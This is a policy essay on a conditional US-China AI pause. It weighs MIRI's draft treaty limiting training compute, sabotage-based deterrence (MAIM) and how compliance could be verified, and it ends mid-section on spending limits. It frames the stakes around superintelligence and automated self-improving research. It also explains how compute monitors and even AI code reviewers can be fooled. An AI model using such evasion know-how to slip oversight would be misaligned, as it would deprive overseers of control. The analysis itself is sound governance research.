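Treasury Secretary Bessent stated the main American objection on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a good argument against a unilateral US pause, which neither the employees' statement nor Anthropic proposes. The argument is weaker against preparing a pause that would start only if China joined. The Center for American Progress notes that if Bessent's view really depends on China, Chinese cooperation could change it.

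It is unclear whether China would join. The companies with the most signatures are all American, so the statement is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories would accept. Beijing would have little reason to agree to a freeze that kept the United States ahead. A ceiling at the same level for both countries would be more attractive to Beijing, because the United States would reach it first and China could then catch up. Washington would like such a ceiling less for the same reason, but it might still agree if it thought the next step was dangerous enough or that its lead would soon disappear anyway.

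A pause could also push work into secrecy. Anthropic admits that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. It points out that countries took decades to build ways to verify other arms agreements, and it doesn't expect to have that long. The best reply is to limit things that are hard to hide. A secret project to match the frontier would need many chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a change in how a laboratory's agents work could be hidden on a single server. Secrecy is therefore a much stronger objection to rules on the internal use of automated researchers than to a limit on total compute. The objection also gets stronger as methods improve and a dangerous project needs fewer chips.

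Other critics suspect the laboratories' motives. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's June appeal was a genuine call to slow down, and said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never agree. Musk did respond favourably to Amodei's September essay (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), though responding favourably is much easier than leaving chips idle. Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

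O'Callahan (2026), himself a signatory, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that the signatories he knows are sincere. They may well be, but sincere people can still write rules that suit their employer. A leading company gains if a pause stops its competitors from catching up, whatever its staff believe. People outside the companies should therefore set the trigger and check the figures. OpenAI has said that the law should require it and other companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly. Congress could impose that requirement on American laboratories without waiting for Beijing, which would also show how many of the companies that endorsed pacing still support it once it is binding.

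## A treaty limiting large training runs, and what happens if it is broken

The most detailed published treaty draft would stop frontier development immediately, possibly for decades, whereas a conditional pause would start only when evaluators raised an alarm and might last six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They concede that no government yet has the political will for it.

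The United States and China would lead the coalition that runs the treaty. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task, and for legal purposes any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training it would take to build such a system, so the draft restricts large training runs, unmonitored clusters of chips and some kinds of research that lead towards it.

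### What a developer could still train

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens would take 300 times the limit. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose a level that they think is safe with 2025 methods and leaves some margin for better ones.

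People could keep using older models whose training exceeded the ceiling. Nobody can recall the open-weight ones, so the draft limits only how much further training they can receive. The treaty's technical agency could exempt training runs for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology from the ceiling, and would supervise those runs.

### One run, from plan to finished model

Suppose a software company in Chengdu wants to train an office assistant with 20 billion parameters on one trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × 20 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That falls in the draft treaty's monitored band, so the company would have the duties the draft sets for that band.

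1. The company plans to use 100 chips, each as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which would finish the run in two weeks. A cluster of that size has to be in a monitored facility, so the company rents the chips there.
2. It reports the run to the technical agency and shows it all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. The agency's staff can read the data on site but can't take copies. The company also lists small changes it might want to make during the run.
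3. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the facility, must each approve in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. If the engineers have a new method that would save a third of the compute, they have to leave it out. They may also have to explain where it came from, since a new method could be evidence of banned research.
4. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it can halt training if the model shows worrying abilities.
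5. The agency receives the finished model and may test it. Other governments get access only if the company agrees.

If the company trained a 200-billion-parameter model on the same data, the run would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty would ban it.

This procedure gives an American official a veto over a Chinese company's product, and the draft doesn't limit the grounds for using it. An inspector could block a training run to protect an American competitor. Fear of retaliation would discourage this, at least while both countries had companies waiting for approval.

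### Chips and research

The treaty would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to bring all these clusters into declared facilities, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for banned training. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it and use it remotely. The agency would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and the United States and China could cap yearly production.

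Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster isn't much use for breaking the main ceiling. The limit on further training is easier to evade, because the same chips would reach 10^23 in 73 days.

The research rules would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods that spread a training run across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better chip manufacturing. The agency would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned work, and each would have to punish people who did it. Research for particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or factory robots, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. Companies could keep running their existing models for customers but could not train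 a much stronger successor.

The chip rules would be harder on China than on the United States. Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and a ban on better chips and chipmaking would keep it that far behind. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need both governments' consent, so Washington could keep blocking them. The gap would matter less than it does now, since neither country could use extra chips to train a stronger model. But chips would still determine how many people and factories could use existing models, so Beijing would probably want compensation.

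### Who could join, and how the halt could end

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore needs other members. To encourage countries to join, it would let members own large clusters and would normally permit them to buy chips. Non-members would normally be refused permission to buy chips, although they could still rent monitored ones abroad.

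Taiwan is an awkward case because its company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, but Beijing does not accept Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for its nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council that decides unanimously. The head of the technical agency could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

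The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and broadly agree on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to carry development forward. Either government could block the end of the halt, even if the other thought these conditions had been met, whereas either could end a pause that expired unless both renewed it. Giving each government this veto makes sense if restarting too early is much more dangerous than restarting too late, as Scher and colleagues believe.

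### If a member breaks the treaty

Suppose American intelligence finds what looks like an undeclared data centre in Inner Mongolia. Washington raises the matter, and Beijing has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation is poor, Washington can ask for a short-notice inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council needs China's vote both to approve the inspection and to find that China broke the treaty. The procedure could work against Brazil or France, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, could each block it.

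The draft allows what it calls Protective Actions as a last resort. If a member has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the site. Except in an emergency, the member should first try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council. It has to explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop when the threat is over. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate. These rules also apply to attacks on countries that never joined.

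The council would review an attack only afterwards, and an attacker with a seat on it could veto a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but China does, and I doubt it would keep its promise not to retaliate if an American missile hit Inner Mongolia.

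A more believable penalty is for the United States to resume training. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the treaty's ceiling in less than three hours and reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. This threat would discourage a government that hoped to pull ahead by cheating, unless it had already built a long lead in secret. But carrying it out would restart the race the treaty is meant to prevent.

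The same speed would help a government that broke the treaty openly. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving the chips in place may give other countries too little time to respond. Destroying the chips and their supply chain might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they rejected this option so that people could keep using today's AI.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable all its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to dismantle the country's data centres in order to leave a treaty. A government determined to leave would probably start training without giving notice.

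Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. These would make it much harder to leave the treaty suddenly, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than risk being dominated. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, these attacks would come before the rival's project succeeded.

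MAIM would let both countries keep developing AI until one of them found the other's progress intolerable. Hendrycks' main example of a red line is fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which a large number of AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that laboratories could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research keeps rising from about a quarter, it is unclear whether Beijing should attack at 50%, 90% or only at 100%, or how it would learn what the share was. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger.

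Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that vague red lines can work. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. They add that regular talks could make the lines clearer over time. This is a fair answer about vagueness, but a laboratory can automate its research without any outward sign, which makes it harder to detect than an attack that shuts down a power grid.

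According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM can be stable only if each side can see the other's project well enough and is able to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

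Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can also restart a spoiled training run from an earlier copy. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why delay is a weak deterrent. Suppose sole control of superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and an attempt costs 10. If sabotage defeats 80% of attempts, trying is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10, while giving up is worth nothing. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to make an attempt worse than giving up. If each successful attack also did 50 worth of damage elsewhere, a success rate above 60% would be enough. This gives states a reason to threaten targets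 that have nothing to do with AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without using nuclear weapons. He fears that the two would watch each other with near paranoia and might start a war over an ambiguous sign. The danger could grow if defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* warns that once projects can resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes will be left.

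Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates most of this danger, and that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone had named the practice. They want the two sides to agree on an order of escalation so that a small attack could serve as a warning. That might well be safer than improvised sabotage, but it doesn't solve the problem of knowing when to attack.

MAIM's proponents call deterrence "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce, not a substitute for them. MAIM's simplest form needs no treaty, but they think more stable forms would include verification. The MIRI treaty contains the same threat of sabotage, but only as a last resort. The threat makes more sense with a treaty because both governments then have a measurable limit and inspectors to check it. MIRI suggests moving the red lines to chip factories and large concentrations of compute,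 which outsiders can see long before a dangerous model exists.

Mazarr would drop the threat and have the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also make themselves harder to hurt, partly by hiding, dispersing and hardening their AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, likewise rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Resilience would discourage a first strike, but hiding and dispersing clusters conflicts with the treaty, which requires large clusters to be in declared places where inspectors can find them. Those places are also the easiest to bomb, so a government would have to choose between making its data centres easy to inspect and protecting them from attack.

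### Would the limits hold, and what would they cost?

Better algorithms are the most serious technical threat to the treaty because they weaken any fixed FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection after three years, the agency would have to lower the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to less than one. Eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

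The rate could be much higher. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggested that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold each year. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the compute needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

Scher and colleagues rely on the research ban to keep better methods from making the treaty's FLOP limits nearly useless within a few years. They expect some progress despite the ban, so the agency would test medium-sized models to see how fast methods were improving and lower the thresholds if necessary.

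The ban looks harder to enforce now than when its drafters wrote it. In August 2025 they judged that existing models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that if AI could automate much of that research, the treaty would also have to control how people use finished models, which would take more invasive measures. AI has since taken on much more of that research. The draft forbids people to use finished models for banned research, but inspectors would have to tell that work apart from ordinary programming on the same chips. A treaty signed today would need much stricter rules on the use of existing models than the draft contains.

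Even the original ban is intrusive. Governments would question researchers, track where they worked and place foreign auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues suggest that states consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop progress in algorithms. They think governments may be able to track many of the people who could do the banned work, since the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers between them.

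Supporters of restricting AI research cite US law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has restricted some information from the moment it is created. But American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional when private citizens produce the information. Nuclear weapons are also easier to control because they require rare materials, whereas a new training algorithm can fit in an email.

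They respond to the objection that the treaty's surveillance would help authoritarian governments by arguing that a race could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an uncontrolled race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to milder limits on compute, which would restrict the largest projects without requiring governments to watch individual scientists.

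Scher and colleagues concede that a long halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI, require the United States to give up its lead, and hurt companies and financial markets. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not give researchers enough time to solve alignment. Leaders could shorten a long halt, but under this draft only if both Washington and Beijing agreed.

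They base their case on the size of the danger, arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the pause. Someone who put the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably prefer a shorter pause, or none.

Scher and colleagues doubt that a short pause would give AI enough time to do the alignment research, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it. Anthropic's agents succeeded in one alignment experiment, which makes a short pause look somewhat more promising than it did in 2025 but doesn't show that it would be enough.

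MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests a sequence of steps toward the treaty, rather than expecting governments to adopt it all at once. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking their own chips. Next they would open secure lines between senior officials, exchange information about their most powerful systems and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps. The incident channel resembles one of the middle steps, but neither government has announced a promise on cyberattacks or a plan to give notice of training runs.

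## How compliance could be checked

Under either a six-month pause or the MIRI treaty, each government would want proof that the other wasn't running a forbidden project, but would also want to keep its own secrets. A data centre that could train a banned model may also serve paying customers, and perhaps the armed forces. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that an inspector who checks how such a site uses its chips could also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

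*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing. The first task is mostly engineering, but the second requires searching a whole country for computing that may not exist.

### Counting chips

A register could give every AI chip an ID number when it leaves the factory and record each sale and move until the chip is scrapped. If the chips in declared data centres add up to the total the factories made, few are left for a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips because a rogue data centre is hard to find once it is built.

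Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC dominates manufacturing and packaging, three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that monitoring these companies could bring new chips under control.

Chips already in use are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China. They expect further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough to fill ten data centres of 100,000 chips each, though many of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses.

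Inspectors could also check where a registered chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could expose a chip smuggled to another continent, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is doing.

China's growing production of its own chips makes a register harder to trust, because chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make don't pass through TSMC. The quantity is still small. IFP's researchers, writing on Noahpinion, put the American advantage in producing AI computing power at 50 to 100 times. But if Chinese factories made a million H100-equivalents a year, and one factory falsely reported 2% of the total as faulty, the register would miss the equivalent of 20,000 H100s. Inspectors would have to work inside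 the factories to catch this, and they would also learn how well Chinese chipmaking is going. Given Washington's export controls, Beijing would have good reason to keep them out.

### Looking for hidden data centres

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the heat, usually with cooling towers or large chillers, but the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd on a satellite image. In the analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

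Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records help a little, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and cold stores. Inspectors would also need the local power company to hand over accurate records.

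These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say deliberate concealment could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. At the chip speeds assumed in the MIRI treaty, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass the treaty's training ceiling in a little over a day, but would take almost a year to complete a frontier-sized run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Satellites are therefore much better at protecting against a secret frontier model than at enforcing a low ceiling.

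A government could also scatter its chips among many small buildings. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would take tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that nobody could be sure all the technicians would keep the secret.

### What inspectors and instruments can tell at a declared site

Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register, trace cables and confirm that a hall full of chips is switched off. None of this needs new technology. But a chip looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors also need a way to tell what it is doing.

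One way to check compliance is to measure the electricity a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software trained to recognize permitted work, which here meant idling and running a finished model, flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

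Two earlier systems learned from labelled examples of training and other work. Kimpson reports that they were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but that detection fell as low as 43% against some disguises they had not learned. A monitor that learns only permitted work doesn't have to anticipate every disguise, but it depends on an honest recording of that work. If an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the monitor may accept training as normal. Inspectors can test the monitor with known training runs, but this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

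False alarms are another difficulty. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors watching 10,000 chips separately would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would have to combine the signals or respond only to longer alarms. The test also used a very small model of 168 million parameters, whereas a frontier run spreads a far larger one over thousands of chips.

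Network limits work by making large training runs slow. Racks of chips that train one model together have to exchange large updates, while a rack that answers questions sends out mostly text. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, an update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to leave the rack. Developers can get round this with training methods that exchange updates less often. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

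Network taps can record the data going in and out of an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only hashes, short codes calculated from the data. A hash doesn't reveal a customer's question. The owner keeps the data, and inspectors can check any piece they ask for against its recorded hash, since altered data would produce a different one. A tap on the outside connection won't stop secret work inside the building, but it makes the results harder to get out.

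### Re-running a sample of the work

With reliable records, inspectors can check a training run by repeating parts of it. The laboratory saves copies of the partly trained model at regular intervals. Inspectors start from one copy, rerun the training with the recorded code and data, and see whether the result matches the next copy. They need to do this on a computer that both sides trust, since the laboratory won't want to hand its model to a rival government.

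AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. If inspectors have to accept approximate matches, a cheat could hide something in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inspectors can usually reproduce a trained model's outputs exactly if they know the hardware, the software settings and how many requests the chip was handling together. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also reproduced results from four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so inspectors might not need identical chips. Nobody has shown the same precision for a whole frontier training run.

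Inspectors need to repeat only a random sample of the recorded segments. If a fraction f of the segments is forbidden work and inspectors check n at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f = 0.01, the chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors would catch the cheating about 95% of the time. For a given f, this chance is almost the same whether the records contain a million segments or a billion.

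At the speeds in the MIRI treaty, one percent of a month's work at a data centre with 100,000 H100s is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the treaty's ceiling. A run that just reached the ceiling would use 0.39% of the month's work.

| Forbidden share of the work | Chance that 300 checks catch it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.39% | 69% | about 775 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |

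The calculation assumes that the owner can't predict which segments inspectors will choose, and that re-running a forbidden segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes it only half the time, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of catching a violation when 1% of segments are forbidden.

The most important assumption is that the owner declared all the work. If the forbidden run took place on chips that aren't in the records, inspectors won't find it however many segments of the records they check. Power meters can help at a known site. If the declared work should have used 6 megawatts and the site drew 8, the owner would need to explain the difference. But sampling at a site in Shanghai would not reveal an undeclared data centre in Inner Mongolia.

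### Chips that report on themselves

The chip itself could do some of this checking. It could count its operations, sign a record of them, or stop working unless it received a fresh licence. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 tiny security circuits spread across an H100 would take up less than 1% of the chip. Nvidia's chips already count some operations to help engineers find faults, but a determined owner could probably tamper with the count.

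Baker and colleagues think that checks built into chips could eventually give the clearest view of how the chips are used. The United States and China, however, would each have reason to distrust such checks in chips made by the other. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had called for tracking the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. But a chip that can send its location to a treaty agency could also send it to American intelligence, and if a chip needs a licence to run, whoever issues the licence could switch it off. Washington would have similar doubts about a Huawei chip that reported on its own compliance.

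Some proposals would require several governments to approve a shutdown. That might ease the fear of a remote switch, although Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. The requirement would not help if a chip had a second function that its maker hadn't disclosed.

Sensors and network taps that are separate from the chips look more promising for these two countries. Engineers from both sides could build them together, take random samples apart, and attach the rest to American or Chinese chips. The devices would still collect sensitive information, but neither government would have to trust a device that only its rival understood.

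### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal violations that instruments miss. A technician might report a building full of undeclared chips, or an interviewer might notice that two researchers give different accounts of the same project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests cash rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for them and their families. A US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion in rewards since 2010.

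The same formula gives a rough estimate of how a project's size affects the chance that someone reports it. Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so that year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. The odds may be lower in China, where someone who told a foreign inspector about a secret state project could face a long prison sentence. A loyal or frightened team can also prepare for interviews, and lie detectors are too unreliable to establish whether its members are telling the truth.

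Each government can also spy on the other. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit insiders and track chip purchases. Nuclear arms treaties from the 1970s onwards protected some of this work by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring, and an AI treaty could do the same. But a government may not want to show its evidence, because that could expose the source, and other countries may not believe an accusation without seeing the evidence.

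### Why automated research is harder to check

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks. AI agents that do automated research rely on inference, which means running a finished model, as a company does to answer customers. Kimpson's monitor was trained to accept inference, so it would probably accept this work too. The agents can also run on scattered chips, since they don't have to exchange the huge updates that training requires.

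Many of the experiments that research needs are small. Scher cites an estimate that about half the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s to develop. The MIRI treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight.

Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting secret research in its later stages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research group would eventually want more chips to test its ideas at scale. If it used a monitored data centre, the treaty's code inspections might expose its new methods. The inspections wouldn't help if the group had a large enough hidden data centre.

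Scher lists 28 ways to check on research and considers automated review the best for laboratories that declare themselves. One AI system would read all their code and experiment logs, and another would examine the requests people and agents send to models. Both systems would report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would see few commercial secrets. But the laboratory would have to prove that nothing bypassed the reviewers, and an AI reviewer can be fooled. The data centre running the research might also handle requests from hospitals and ministries, and I doubt that either government would let its rival's software read those.

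Automation also leaves fewer people to interview. A secret laboratory that once needed 200 researchers might need only 20, along with many AI agents. A legal ban would still deter most companies and scientists. Scher guesses that it might cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A ban would do less to stop a project that the government itself was running in secret.

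### How much is ready

The methods are at very different stages of development.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Estimated cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Possible now | Labour-intensive |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now | Little preparation |
| Location checks by reply time | Needs some engineering | Under $1 million over several years |
| Network taps on outside connections | Proposed designs | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost |
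| Network taps inside a data centre | Needs gradual introduction | About 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Needs research | No reliable estimate |
| Operation counters built into chips | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |

The figures for location checks and built-in counters come from Ansari's review, and those for taps come from Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. For a data centre that cost $10 billion, taps on the outside connections would cost less than $1 million, and taps throughout the building $20 million to $150 million. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, but time may be. Even if chip companies started work on built-in counters today, the counters would not be common until about 2032 to 2034.

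Barely 50 people worldwide are working on ways to check compliance, according to a guest post on Noahpinion, which also says that no verification technology for AI is mature. The post calls for government and industry to build a pilot data centre and run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. The contest is a good idea, because a monitoring system hasn't been tested hard enough if only its designers have tried to fool it. The post predicts that if the two governments reached a deal before the technology was ready, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

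*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) looks for measures that governments could introduce within about a year, using existing laws and institutions, to enforce chip export rules. Better records of where chips go would also help a later treaty, although Beijing might reasonably see these measures as part of the American effort to hold China back.

The checks also have to detect violations early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries keep adding chips. A country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier in secret at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years, because it would have more computing power. As the time to respond shrinks, each side has to pay for closer monitoring, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.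 Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a long pause would need either much cheaper checks or a limit on new chips.

Even with good instruments, the two governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley points out that neither number followed from the science. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Washington and Beijing could make a similar compromise by limiting large training runs but not automated research. That would be much easier to verify, but automated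 research is the activity that most worries the supporters of pacing.

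## Joint limits on spending on compute

If the US and China couldn't verify a limit on automated research, they might instead limit how much their companies spend on chips, buildings and power. A new data centre is much harder to hide than a change in how a laboratory's AI agents do research.

The claim that the world is overinvesting in compute can mean that American and Chinese spending cancels out, that many data centres will never earn back their cost, or that construction is outpacing the electricity supply and safety research. Only the first gives the two countries a reason, by itself, to make a deal. If Microsoft builds a data centre that nobody wants, its shareholders lose money whatever China does, and Microsoft can stop building without an international agreement. Electricity shortages in Virginia are a matter for American regulators. Weak safety research does endanger other countries,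 but limits on dangerous training or on automated research would address that more directly than limits on spending.

### How spending cancels out

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth V. One spends x, the other spends y, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y). The economist Gordon Tullock analysed contests of this kind in 1980. This model covers only money and leaves out catastrophe, which the race-or-pace game includes.

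The first side can expect to gain Vx/(x + y) − x. One more dollar raises its expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)², so it keeps spending until that amount falls to one dollar. The two sides are identical, so they spend the same amount in equilibrium. Setting y = x gives V/(4x) = 1, so each side spends V/4, or 250 if V = 1,000.

| Case | Spending | Chance of winning | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
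| Both race | 250 each | 50% each | 250 each |
| Both halve their spending | 125 each | 50% each | 375 each |
| One side breaks the deal | 229 | 65% | 418 |
| The other side keeps it | 125 | 35% | 229 |

If both sides halve their spending, the odds stay even and each is 125 better off. But either side could then gain more by raising its spending to about 229, which would leave the other side worse off than with no deal.

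The deal therefore needs checks, but they don't have to catch cheating very quickly. If the contest were repeated every year, a country that cheated would gain 43 for each year it went unnoticed and lose 125 for each year after the deal collapsed. Large data centres take about two years to build, so inspectors would have a good chance of noticing one before it opened.

### What the two countries are spending

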